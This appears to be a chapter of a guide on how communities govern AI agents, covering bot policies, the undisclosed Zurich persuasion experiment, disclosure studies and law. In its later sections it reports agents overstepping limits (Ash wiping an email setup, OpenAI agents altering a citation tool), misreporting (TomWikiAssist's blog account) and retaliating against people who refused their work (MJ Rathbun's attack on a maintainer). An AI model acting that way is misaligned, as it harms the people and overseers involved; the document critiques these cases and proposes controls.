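Operators of language-model agents don't always realise that such rules apply to them. According to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), people kept connecting OpenClaw agents and similar software to the network, although a combination of its policies forbade this. Several sent emails suggesting they thought their agents were exempt.

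The staff's reasoning is useful for people who run agents elsewhere. Bots must not join a channel without its operators' permission, and staff assume that a language model may at any time take any action its program allows. An agent that can join channels by itself might therefore join one without permission, whatever its instructions say, and staff may ban software prone to this. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants their agent to comply should remove its ability to join channels and connect it only to those that have agreed, because an instruction in the persona file would not be enough.

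Rules also need enforcement. In 2024, researchers at the University of Notre Dame got bots onto all eight of the large social media platforms they tested. Both the models and the platforms' checks have changed since then, but the result shows that a rule against bots may do little to keep them out.

Wikipedia has since added filters to its English edition that flag possible AI-generated text, which began running in December 2025. Filters that look for citations copied from AI tools followed in September 2026. Since autumn 2026, a tool in Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste in text containing hidden traces of a chatbot. The warning should help people who don't know the rules, but it won't reach an agent that sends its edits directly through Wikipedia's programming interface.

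In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said it had found edits it believed came from OpenAI's agents. Nobody had requested approval for the edits, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). Almost all were tests in sandboxes, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so the agents could fetch data from other sites through it. The agents also made millions of automated requests, and their queries may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikidata service in May. An agent can burden a community without posting anything, so its operator should also ask how much it may read, and how fast. Under the bot policy, operators who need large parts of the encyclopedia should already be downloading a ready-made copy.

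The Foundation had to investigate to find out whose agents these were, and it was concerned about the effort this took. It wants companies to run agents in a way that lets non-profit sites easily identify them and choose how the agents interact with their services. A community can make rules for agents, but it has trouble applying them to an agent it can't easily identify.

### The argument for keeping agents out

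Some communities would rather have no agents at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. Volunteers' time is scarce, and agents use it up.
2. An agent's errors are costly to find.
3. An agent cannot be held to account.
4. The community exists for people.

The alternative is gated admission, in which a community keeps agents out by default but lets one in for a defined task, on terms it can withdraw. English Wikipedia treats bots this way. Gated admission can reduce the burdens described in the first three premises. The fourth premise is about what a community is for, so it needs a different kind of answer.

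Volunteers' time is scarce, as the flood of reports before Wikipedia's March rule showed. An approval process moves much of the work to the operator, who has to define the task, show that people want it, check the trial and repair any damage, but volunteers still have to review the request and the trial. Suppose that review takes them five hours in total, and each of the bot's edits saves somebody 30 seconds. After 600 edits, the bot has saved as much time as the review took. A bot that repairs links across an encyclopedia can easily make that many edits, but an agent that helps with whatever comes up on a small forum may never do so. Scarce time is therefore a reason to refuse most general-purpose agents and admit some specialised ones.

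Finding errors takes more work for some tasks than for others. A volunteer can check a repaired link by clicking on it. To check a generated paragraph with six citations, the volunteer has to find and read six sources, and Wiki Education warned in January 2026 that generated text often fails this check. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer still has to read all six sources to find one. A community can admit agents only for work that is quick to verify, or let them suggest changes that a person then makes. The number of suggestions needs a limit, because somebody has to read them too.

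The premise about accountability is true of the agent but not of its operator. A block does little to deter a program, but an established editor can lose a reputation built over years. The bot policy uses this by requiring the operator to have an account in good standing and to be clearly identified on the bot's page. Requiring approval settles who is responsible before the first edit. This is more reliable than asking the agent after a complaint, because The Wikipedian points out that an agent might reveal its operator's identity without consent or make one up. Neither an approval requirement nor a ban can establish who is responsible when operators never apply.

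The remaining premise is that the community exists for people. Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, said after the OpenAI incident that Wikipedia "was designed for humans". But most people come to Wikipedia for its articles, and a reader whose link works has no reason to care whether a bot repaired it. Members of a support group for bereaved parents come for each other. They value a reply because another parent wrote it, so an agent would be out of place there even if it were perfectly accurate, accountable and took up none of their time. No trial could change this, and such a community has good reason to refuse agents altogether.

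Newcomers to a wiki often learn to edit by making small repairs, and an agent that makes them all in one night leaves nothing easy for the next person. Kuo and colleagues list crowding out members' contributions among the unintended harms that bots can cause. A community could reserve some tasks for people even if an agent would do them better, and the agent's operator should accept that decision without asking for proof of harm.

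An approval process also needs somebody to run it, which is a reason to exclude agents from small communities. Fortune (2026) reported that agents from the same OpenAI incidents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with their tasks. A teacher can't be expected to set up an approvals group or write a policy on agents in advance. If a site has no rule on bots, an operator should therefore ask whoever runs it, and keep the agent out until they say yes.

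## Disclosure: saying that an account is an agent and who answers for it

Disclosure means telling the members who will read an agent's posts that software runs the account and, in fuller forms, who is responsible for it. Asking the site's owner for permission informs only the owner.

Suppose an agent repairs links on a gardening forum, and its profile reads: "I am an AI agent. The forum member oakleaf runs me. If I get something wrong, message oakleaf, who reads messages every evening and can switch me off." The profile labels the account as an agent, names its operator and gives a way to reach them. It doesn't prove that oakleaf runs the agent, since whoever wrote it could have named anyone, but oakleaf can prove it by listing the agent on their own profile.

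| Disclosure | What members can do with it | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Decide whether to answer an agent, and apply the rules for bots | Anyone to complain to |
| Operator's name | See who is supposed to be responsible | A reason to believe it |
| Proof of the link | Hold the right person responsible | A reply from that person |
| Working contact | Get a mistake fixed or the agent stopped | Possibly the operator's identity |

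Labelling an account as an agent, naming its operator and making that operator reachable are separate steps, and one does not guarantee the others. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer, had an anonymous operator. TomWikiAssist named its operator, but an agent's statement does not prove who runs it. If an agent is damaging a volunteer's page, an anonymous operator who answers within an hour is more useful to the volunteer than a named one who answers in a week.

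A label identifying an account as an agent works best where people will see it. Reddit's informal guidelines for bots encourage developers to put "bot" in the username, which appears beside every comment, whereas readers would have to open the profile to see a label there.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed agents on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

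The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the agents worked. Language models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. The winning reply appeared after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

Some replies used only the text of the post. For others, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The prompt for this step included the false statement that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. A third group of replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

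The accounts also gave false personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of the more than 1,700 comments they posted. One account described being a victim of statutory rape at 15, another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17%, those in the forum's own style 9% and human replies 3%. Profiling strangers therefore raised the success rate by only one percentage point over generic replies.

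The gap between agents and people is less certain than these figures suggest. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded 583 that later disappeared. If posters who kept their opinion were more likely to delete the thread, the agents' rates are too high. A delta is also a public courtesy that the forum encourages, and nobody checked whether the opinion stayed changed. Still, the generic replies did better on average than about 98% of the forum's regular commenters, so low-effort human replies don't explain the whole gap.

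The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about disclosure is that no agent said it was an agent, so the results can't show whether a label would have made the agents less persuasive. They also can't show how much the agents' invented lives helped them persuade people.

The researchers reported that no user had raised a concern that AI wrote the comments. But Reddit itself removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, although the order of events is unclear.

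The forum's moderators told members about the experiment in late April 2025 and complained to the university. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator says the team is happy to help researchers who ask first but will not accept researchers manipulating members. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so.

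The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also called the risks minimal and said suppressing publication would be out of proportion. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. They said they had permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports.

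### The right to know

The usual argument for disclosure assumes that people have a right to know when they are dealing with software, that knowing changes how they respond, and that labels will be honest.

One reader of Retraction Watch argued that the words had the effect, not the identity of the author, and that everyone on the forum was using a pseudonym anyway. This is a fair point about some comments, since anyone can judge an argument about teachers' pay without knowing who wrote it. But a commenter who reports what they have seen at a domestic violence shelter is asking readers to rely on their experience, and the agent had none. With a label, readers would have known to disregard the story.

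People also have a claim to decide how they spend their time. Someone who writes a long, careful answer on r/changemyview may be trying to reach another person, and might not have written it for a program. If they were answering a program without knowing it, they lost that choice, even if the program's arguments were excellent.

Undisclosed agents harm the people around them too. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. Abuse survivors may now have to convince readers that they are real people.

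The researchers said in their defence that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Labelling each comment probably would have, but they could have asked the moderators. Another reader of Retraction Watch cited the ethicist Sissela Bok, who argued that people can consent to a type of secret even when they can't be told the details. Members could have voted on whether to allow studies with hidden agents, without learning when one was running. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

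### Whether a label changes how people respond

There is little experimental evidence that labels protect people from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of a policy. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it and another that a human policy expert had, and they didn't tell the third who wrote it. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups.

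The comparison between the AI and human labels is the closest to the Zurich case, where readers apparently took the agents for people. The AI label reduced the shift in opinion by about 1 point overall and by 1.8 points among participants who believed the label. The second result was just short of statistical significance, so a small effect is possible. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and a label might matter more for a made-up personal story.

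In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each hold a live conversation about a policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for it and to hide that goal. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

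Opinions moved 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot, so they learned almost nothing from the AI label. The instructions gave them new information and cut the persuasion roughly in half. Participants who saw the instructions also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly, which gives a campaign a reason to leave the instructions out.

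A fuller label does not always reduce influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which a basic AI label again made no measurable difference. Warnings that the system tended to flatter and agree with users slightly lowered people's trust in it but had little effect on whether they followed its advice. People may find a general warning about flattery harder to use than a statement of what the chatbot is about to argue.

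Labels have clearer effects on trust and on people's willingness to engage:

- Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a news article to a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. An AI label lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy it described, but support for the policy did not change.
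- *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI, even if participants already suspected it.
- Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave small awards to Reddit users from an account that looked human or one that openly called itself a bot. Recipients were significantly more likely to send a message back to the apparent human.

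Lower trust would be useful if it applied mainly to false statements. But in an experiment with more than 400 people, described by The Debrief, an AI label made false science posts more credible and true ones less credible. Readers may draw the wrong conclusion about whether a post is accurate from a label that only identifies who wrote it.

An operator who discloses that an account is an agent will therefore lose some replies and some trust, but one who hides it may lose more. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) preferred comments labeled as human, but they liked comments labeled as AI better than comments with no information about the author. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's work also suggests a better label for any agent that tries to change minds. If a seed company pays for the gardening agent, the agent's profile should name the company and list what the company has told it to recommend.

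### Whether labels are honest

The operators of the Zurich accounts chose not to label them. Anyone who benefits when an account passes as human has the same incentive to omit the label, and the incentive is stronger because people trust an account less after it discloses that it is an agent.

Platforms can add labels themselves, but they miss a lot. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube had labelled only 33% of the posts that experts identified as deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images or video. When the researchers uploaded AI-generated files that still contained the standard hidden markers of their origin, the platforms labelled 61% of them. An earlier audit that they cite looked at automated AI accounts on TikTok in August 2025. Fewer than half of those accounts' posts had any label, and TikTok itself had labelled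 only 1% of the posts.

These figures are for images and video, which can carry hidden markers in the file. A forum comment that someone pastes in as plain text has no such file, so a platform has less evidence of where it came from.

If only some agents are labeled, readers may assume that every unlabeled account belongs to a person. Suppose agents run 200 of a forum's 1,000 accounts, and half of those 200 are labeled. Of the 900 unlabeled accounts, 100 are agents, so a reader who takes them all for people will be wrong about one in nine. Research cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that is unlabeled. Communities should therefore not treat a missing label as proof that a person runs the account.

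### Signed requests, agent identifiers and personhood credentials

A digital signature can prove the link between an agent and its operator. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on a website they control. Whenever the agent posts a comment, its program uses the private key to sign the request and the current time. The forum fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the private key, and nobody has altered the signed parts. The forum can also use the signed time to reject an old request that someone has copied and resent. HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard, specifies how to sign web requests.

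If OpenAI had signed its agents' requests, the Wikimedia Foundation could have traced the agents with much less work. But a signature does not show that the operator is honest or will answer a complaint. The private key also needs protection, because an OpenClaw agent can read files and run commands, and a stranger might trick it into revealing a key stored on the same machine. It is safer for a separate program to hold the key and sign requests without letting the agent see the key.

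An agent identifier is a permanent code for one agent, like a car's registration number. It points to a record of who operates the agent, what it is for and how to report a problem. If several platforms used the same identifiers, they could recognise an agent that one of them had banned, even under a new username. They could also count the unsolicited messages a person had received across those platforms from one operator's agents.

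It is hard to decide when an agent has become a different one. Its operator can switch language models, and it may rewrite its own persona file. If new identifiers are easy to get, an operator can also discard one with a bad record. For both reasons, the record should be tied to the operator, so that a new agent starts with its operator's history.

Personhood credentials let people prove that they are not agents. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *Personhood credentials* as a defence against deception by AI. An issuer first checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. The applicant then stores the credential, for example on a phone. When a forum asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum learns that the user holds a valid credential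 but not who the user is. According to *Personhood Credentials* (2025), some systems scan the iris to stop one person from enrolling twice.

If each credential allowed only one account per forum, the Zurich team would have needed 34 people to open its 34 accounts. But a credential proves only that a person obtained it. A researcher could still have opened an account with their own credential and used it to post an agent's comments. Credentials therefore limit how many accounts a deceiver can run, but not what those accounts post.

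### The privacy objection

Disclosure can expose people to harm. An operator whose agent makes an embarrassing mistake might receive threats at home if their name is public. Many communities also depend on pseudonyms, and someone who wants to write about abuse should not have to scan an eye to prove they are human. The issuer of a personhood credential knows who enrolled, even if the forum learns nothing about its users. People who can't or won't enrol may lose access.

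A community needs to be able to reach an agent's operator and stop the agent, but it doesn't need the operator's legal name to do either. Oakleaf can use a pseudonym and still have a reputation on the forum to lose. A platform that needs a legal name can keep it private and release it only under published rules.

The Zurich case shows that anonymous operators can be held accountable through an institution, though not smoothly. The moderators and the university both withheld the researchers' names, but the moderators could still complain to the university, which could issue a warning. However, when journalists wrote to the researchers' anonymous email address, the researchers referred them to the university, and Swissinfo reported confusion over who was responsible. An anonymous operator needs a contact with the authority to act.

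The reply is much weaker for personhood credentials, because they make every human member prove they are human to address a problem caused by other people's agents. Communities should try requirements on agents first. Credentials are easier to justify for a vote or petition than for ordinary conversation, because one person with 34 accounts could decide the outcome.

### What the law requires in December 2026

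California's bot disclosure law took effect on 1 July 2019 (Menaldo, 2019, *I Am Robot*). *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (California Legislature) prohibits using a bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. A person who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

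This law would not apply to the gardening agent, even without a label, as long as the agent sold nothing. It probably would not apply to the Zurich accounts either, since they argued about opinions and were not trying to sway an election.

A 2025 California bill would have gone further by requiring bots to disclose that they were bots at first contact and to answer questions about their identity truthfully (BillTrack50, *CA AB410*). A committee held the bill in August 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025). The governor signed a separate law on customer service chatbots on 28 September 2026, and its official summary still lists the older bot rule as existing law (reprinted in GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026).

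The European Union's rules are broader. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later but left most of Article 50 on schedule, according to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The exception gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect, and that deadline has also passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

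The duty most relevant to social agents falls on providers, the companies or people who develop a system and put it on the market. Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* (2026) lists AI agents among the systems this duty covers. Deployers, who use such systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters* (2026) notes an exemption for text that has undergone human review or editorial control. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment, so they might have qualified for it.

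These rules fit a company's chatbot better than a hobbyist's agent on a forum. The Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal capacity from the deployer's duties. It is also less clear who the provider is when someone connects an open-source program such as OpenClaw to a company's language model and writes the persona file themselves. Article 50 requires disclosure that the system is AI, but it does not require an agent to name its operator or offer a working contact, so communities that want those have to require them in their own rules.

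### Honest agents that behave badly

An agent can comply with all of this and still do harm. If it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the dose is just as dangerous when the account is accurately labeled. The agents that wrote to DB Pro said they were AI, but the company still had to read their emails.

Having "Bot" in its name did not keep CyberBot II from damaging references. The damage ended because Wikipedians could reach its developer.

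## How an agent should respond when people refuse its work

MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist both disclosed that they were software, and both behaved worst after people refused their work. In February 2026, Rathbun published an attack on the matplotlib volunteer who had closed its code submission. A month later, TomWikiAssist accepted that Wikipedia's editors were right to block it, but it filed a complaint against one of them and criticised others on its blog. Any community that reviews contributions will refuse some, so an operator should decide in advance how the agent will respond.

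### MJ Rathbun's attack on a maintainer

Volunteers review the code that goes into matplotlib, a software library downloaded about 130 million times a month. They were receiving so much poor AI-generated code that they began requiring every submission to have a human behind it who understands the change. One of these volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, had found a small way to make the library faster. He wrote it up as a practice task for new programmers, which took him longer than making the change himself.

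Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, replaced a slow array function in three files and measured a drop in running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the submission with a note that the task was meant for human contributors.

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own account, lists what it did next. It looked up Shambaugh's profile and his past work on matplotlib, and found at least seven performance improvements that the project had accepted. One had made some code 25% faster, while the agent's own change had achieved 36%, so it accused him of hypocrisy. It wrote a post with his name in the title, published it on its website and put a link under the closed submission.

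AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints the first of Shambaugh's four blog posts of that title. He quotes the agent, Rathbun, as claiming that Shambaugh rejected its code out of insecurity, to protect "his little fiefdom". Rathbun had also searched the web for personal information about Shambaugh and presented invented details as facts.

The comparison of speeds didn't address the reason for the refusal, which was that the task existed to teach people. According to Shambaugh's second post, the maintainers also later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to accept from anyone.

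Only afterwards did Rathbun write, in its list of next steps, that it might appeal to the other maintainers if the "gatekeeping" continued. Shambaugh told the agent in his reply on the closed submission that a suitable first response would have been a comment asking for an explanation.

The agent then apologised. In the copy preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), it wrote "I crossed a line" and agreed that it should have asked for clarification instead of escalating. But it left the attack online. Shambaugh estimated, without counting systematically, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog. This suggests that an apology in a separate post does not undo the damage.

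### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement quoted in the Shamblog's fourth post. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They told it to schedule its own reminders to check for mentions, look for projects, submit code and respond to comments. They also told it to blog often, so that they could read about its work without getting messages from it.

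The operator supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication. After the agent told them about the angry reaction, they wrote only that it should act more professionally. They did not explain why they kept it running for another six days.

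The operator's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", since the surrounding sentences are denials, but nobody can check the statement against the agent's logs.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His strongest evidence for autonomy is the agent's GitHub activity, which The Shamblog's third post describes. The agent, Rathbun, worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. It also produced two posts of about a thousand words each faster than a person could have researched and written them.

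This evidence makes it unlikely that a human was posing as an AI, but it is less useful for judging whether the operator was involved. Sending an agent the message "write a post about him" takes a few seconds and would leave no trace on GitHub. One of Shambaugh's readers also doubted that the attack was the agent's own idea, because its tone was so different from that of the rest of the blog. Shambaugh had treated the attack as autonomous since his first post, so he was not a neutral judge, though he set out the evidence against his view. The 75% is a careful guess that depends heavily on believing an anonymous operator.

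### Persona files as a cause of hostility

Rathbun's persona file opened with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Under "Don't stand down", it told the agent to push back and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. Other lines encouraged strong opinions, calling things out and free speech. The file told the agent to ask for help only after it had tried to work things out and got stuck.

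This file was in the model's prompt, so the model read Shambaugh's refusal together with an instruction not to back down. A model playing an important and embattled programmer could easily treat a closed submission as bullying, even though it isn't. Shambaugh told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he didn't think the behaviour was "that far outside the rails". The internet has many examples of opinionated people lashing out, and the model's role resembled theirs.

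The file also contained the vague rule "Don't be an asshole", which did not prevent the attack. "Don't stand down" applied more directly to a dispute. A model that has described a refusal as discrimination may also describe its own attack as standing up for justice, so the rule against bad behaviour no longer seems to apply. A more useful rule would cover the specific situation: "If someone closes your submission, you may ask once for the reason. Accept the answer and do not write about the person."

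Nobody knows who wrote the hostile lines. Some contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, but others read like AI writing. The operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added to the file. The agent was allowed to edit the file and had spent time on Moltbook early on, so some of the hostile tone may have come from there. Shambaugh thought the operator had most likely written several lines and the agent had added or changed others.

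The file's effect is also uncertain, because nobody has given the same agent the same refusal without those lines. An operator could run this test before deploying an agent. With publishing switched off, they could show it Shambaugh's closing note twenty times with "Don't stand down" in the file and twenty times without, then compare what it tried to do. The test should also include rude and mistaken refusals, because volunteers sometimes send them.

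### TomWikiAssist's complaint about Wikipedia editors

Bryan Jacobs, a software engineer who thought important subjects were missing from Wikipedia, operated the agent TomWikiAssist. He told it to write about whatever it found interesting, according to Al Jazeera's *روبوت يحرر الموسوعة.. صدمة ويكيبيديا تكشف مستقبل المعرفة*, which recounts his interview with the journalist Bill Adair. In early March 2026 the agent edited pages and created articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for long-term predictions. Volunteers flagged its writing on 6 March, and an administrator soon blocked the agent as an unapproved bot.

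Several days later, the administrator asked whether Jacobs had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or the agent had decided to on its own. The agent replied that Jacobs had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles itself, and that he had not reviewed the edits before they appeared (TomWikiAssist, 2026, *The Interrogation*). This reply was appropriate because the administrator had asked for the information and needed to know who was in control.

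Editors also tried to halt the agent and find out more about its operator. It responded with a complaint on its own talk page, the only place it could still write. The Wikipedian reports that it cited the rules against incivility, harassment and personal attacks. It objected that an editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It described the attempt to halt it as harassment and the requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private person. The block kept it from posting on the noticeboard for such complaints, so it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing one there. It then lost access to its talk page too.

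The agent then wrote on its blog that the block was "Fair", but it described some of the editors as hostile and left out the complaint it had filed. It also warned other agents on Moltbook. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes it as saying that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but The Wikipedian's timeline puts it at less than a week. Readers who saw only the blog would have been misled about both the editors' patience and the agent's conduct.

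It is unclear how much of this the agent decided for itself. Gizmodo reports that Jacobs told 404 Media he "might have suggested" writing about the experience. He also called the ban an overreaction, but he told Adair that he accepted full responsibility for the agent's mistakes and had some regret about the distress it had caused editors.

### A drastic measure with the wrong person's approval

An agent can also overreact when nobody has refused its work. In *Agents of Chaos*, the laboratory study of OpenClaw agents, a researcher named Natalie asked the agent Ash to keep a fictional password secret. Ash belonged to another researcher, Chris. Ash revealed that a secret existed, but not what it was, and Natalie then asked it to delete the email containing the password.

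Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When Natalie kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its local email setup, which had taken a long time to install, and reported success. It had lost access to its mail, but Shapira and colleagues found that the secret email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Chris told Ash, "You broke my toy," and had to reinstall the setup.

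The researchers compare Ash's behaviour to the way people find it easier to do harm when they believe they have a good moral reason. Ash was protecting a confidence, and Rathbun described its attack as a fight against prejudice. The comparison covers only the agents' stated reasons, since nobody knows whether an agent has motives like a person's. A designer can't treat a noble justification in an agent's draft as evidence that the action is reasonable.

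Ash asked for confirmation twice, but from someone who had no authority over the email account. An approval step protects the owner only if the agent sends the request to the owner. Ash should also have considered less drastic options, such as asking Natalie to change the password.

### Appeal and retaliation

An agent appeals when it asks someone who can change a decision to reconsider it, and gives reasons about the work or the rule. It retaliates when it punishes a person for refusing. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask who could act on the message, and whether the message would still serve its purpose without the details about the person. Politeness does not distinguish them, since an agent can do either one politely or clumsily.

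Rathbun could have made a legitimate appeal by writing under its closed submission, "I missed that this task was for new human contributors. Is there another task open to agents?" This would have taken perhaps a minute of Shambaugh's time and might have led to useful work. If he had said no, appealing again with the same reasons would have been pestering. Submitting the same code from another account would have been evasion, even if nothing in the submission was hostile.

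A public post about the policy is a harder case. Reserving easy tasks for beginners has drawbacks, and a project's users may reasonably want to discuss them. An accurate post that describes the rule, gives the measured speed-up and names nobody could contribute to that discussion. But Shambaugh asked agents in his reply not to comment on matplotlib's AI policy, because the maintainers were already debating it and unsolicited advocacy from agents didn't help. An agent should respect that request. An operator who disagrees with the policy can argue against it from their own account and answer the replies.

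When and where an agent posts about a refusal also matters. If it publishes a post about "matplotlib's policy" an hour after the refusal and links to it under the closed submission, it puts pressure on the one maintainer who closed it, and leaving out his name would hardly reduce that pressure.

When an agent publishes a post about the person who refused its work, the post is nearly always retaliation, even if every fact in it is true. Rathbun used Shambaugh's real contribution of a 25% speed-up to embarrass him, and no reader of its blog had the authority to reopen the submission. If an agent finds evidence of real misconduct, such as a maintainer rejecting code and then submitting it as their own, it should give the evidence to its operator, who can take it to the project's conduct committee. The agent should not accuse the person in public, because a model's reading of someone's motives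 is too unreliable.

TomWikiAssist's complaint falls between these cases. The agent cited written rules and asked for a recognised procedure, as in an appeal, but it did not contest the block, which it considered fair. It asked for action against an editor who had tried to stop an unapproved program, and granting that request would have made such programs harder to stop. Its concern for its operator's privacy had some merit, but the agent had already published his name. Jacobs could have raised any real grievance himself, and editors would have known whom they were dealing with.

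### Which measures would have broken the chain

The agent Rathbun had its work refused, treated the refusal as an injustice, researched the person who refused it, then wrote and published an attack on him. Its operator then learned of the reaction and let the agent continue. Measures can interrupt this sequence at several points, but nobody has tested the ones below on these cases.

| Measure | Link it breaks | Rathbun | TomWikiAssist |
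|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal is final after one appeal | Refusal to dispute | Ends with a question to the maintainers | Prevents the complaint |
| Approval for posts about people | Draft to publication | Works if the operator reads the draft | Doubtful, since the operator may have suggested the blog post |
| No self-editing of the persona file | Experience to hostile persona | Works if the agent added the hostile lines | No known effect |
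| Limits outside the persona file | Decision to action | Works if the agent can't publish on its own | Prevents unapproved edits and posts |
| Alert and automatic pause | Refusal to further action | Stops the agent before the attack | Stops the agent when the block begins |

The program has to recognise a refusal before it can treat it as final. A reviewer who asks for changes is inviting another attempt, but one who closes the submission is usually refusing it. When a submission closes or an administrator blocks the account, the program can mark the task as refused. If the community offers an appeal route, the agent may send one message there. Otherwise it drops the task. The restriction should also apply everywhere else the agent can write, because Rathbun could still have used its blog if only the closed submission had been locked.

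If the agent had needed approval before publishing about a named person, the operator would have seen the attack before it went out. A simple version of this rule holds any draft that contains the name or username of someone the agent has dealt with. It will also hold harmless posts, such as one thanking a reviewer, and it will miss phrases such as "the maintainer who closed my submission". Holding every post about refused work would catch those too, though the operator would have a little more to read. An operator who answers "you respond, dont ask me" might well approve a draft unread, but the approval would at least make clear who had authorised the post.

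The operator can easily limit edits to the persona file by making it read-only for the agent and letting the agent propose changes, which take effect only after the operator accepts them. This prevents gradual drift towards hostility but does nothing about hostile lines that the operator wrote. Keeping every old version of the file is also worthwhile, because a dated history would have shown when "Don't stand down" was added and probably who added it.

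Limits outside the persona file could have stopped the attack regardless of the file's contents. Rathbun used the same GitHub command-line program to submit code, look up Shambaugh, publish its website and post the link. The operator could have given it credentials to submit code but not to update the website, and published its weekly report themselves. The agent could still have written an insulting comment on the submission, so comments after a refusal need a limit as well. A monitor could also have warned the operator when the agent started searching a maintainer's history minutes after he rejected its submission.

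Alerts alone are the weakest of these measures. Rathbun told its operator about the negative reaction, and the operator sent a short remark about professionalism. But the attack was already public by then, and 51 hours of the agent's 59-hour stretch of activity came after the attack was published. An alert should therefore go out as soon as the work is refused and pause the agent until the operator replies. If a project closes many submissions for routine reasons, the pause can apply only to that project, so the agent can keep working elsewhere.

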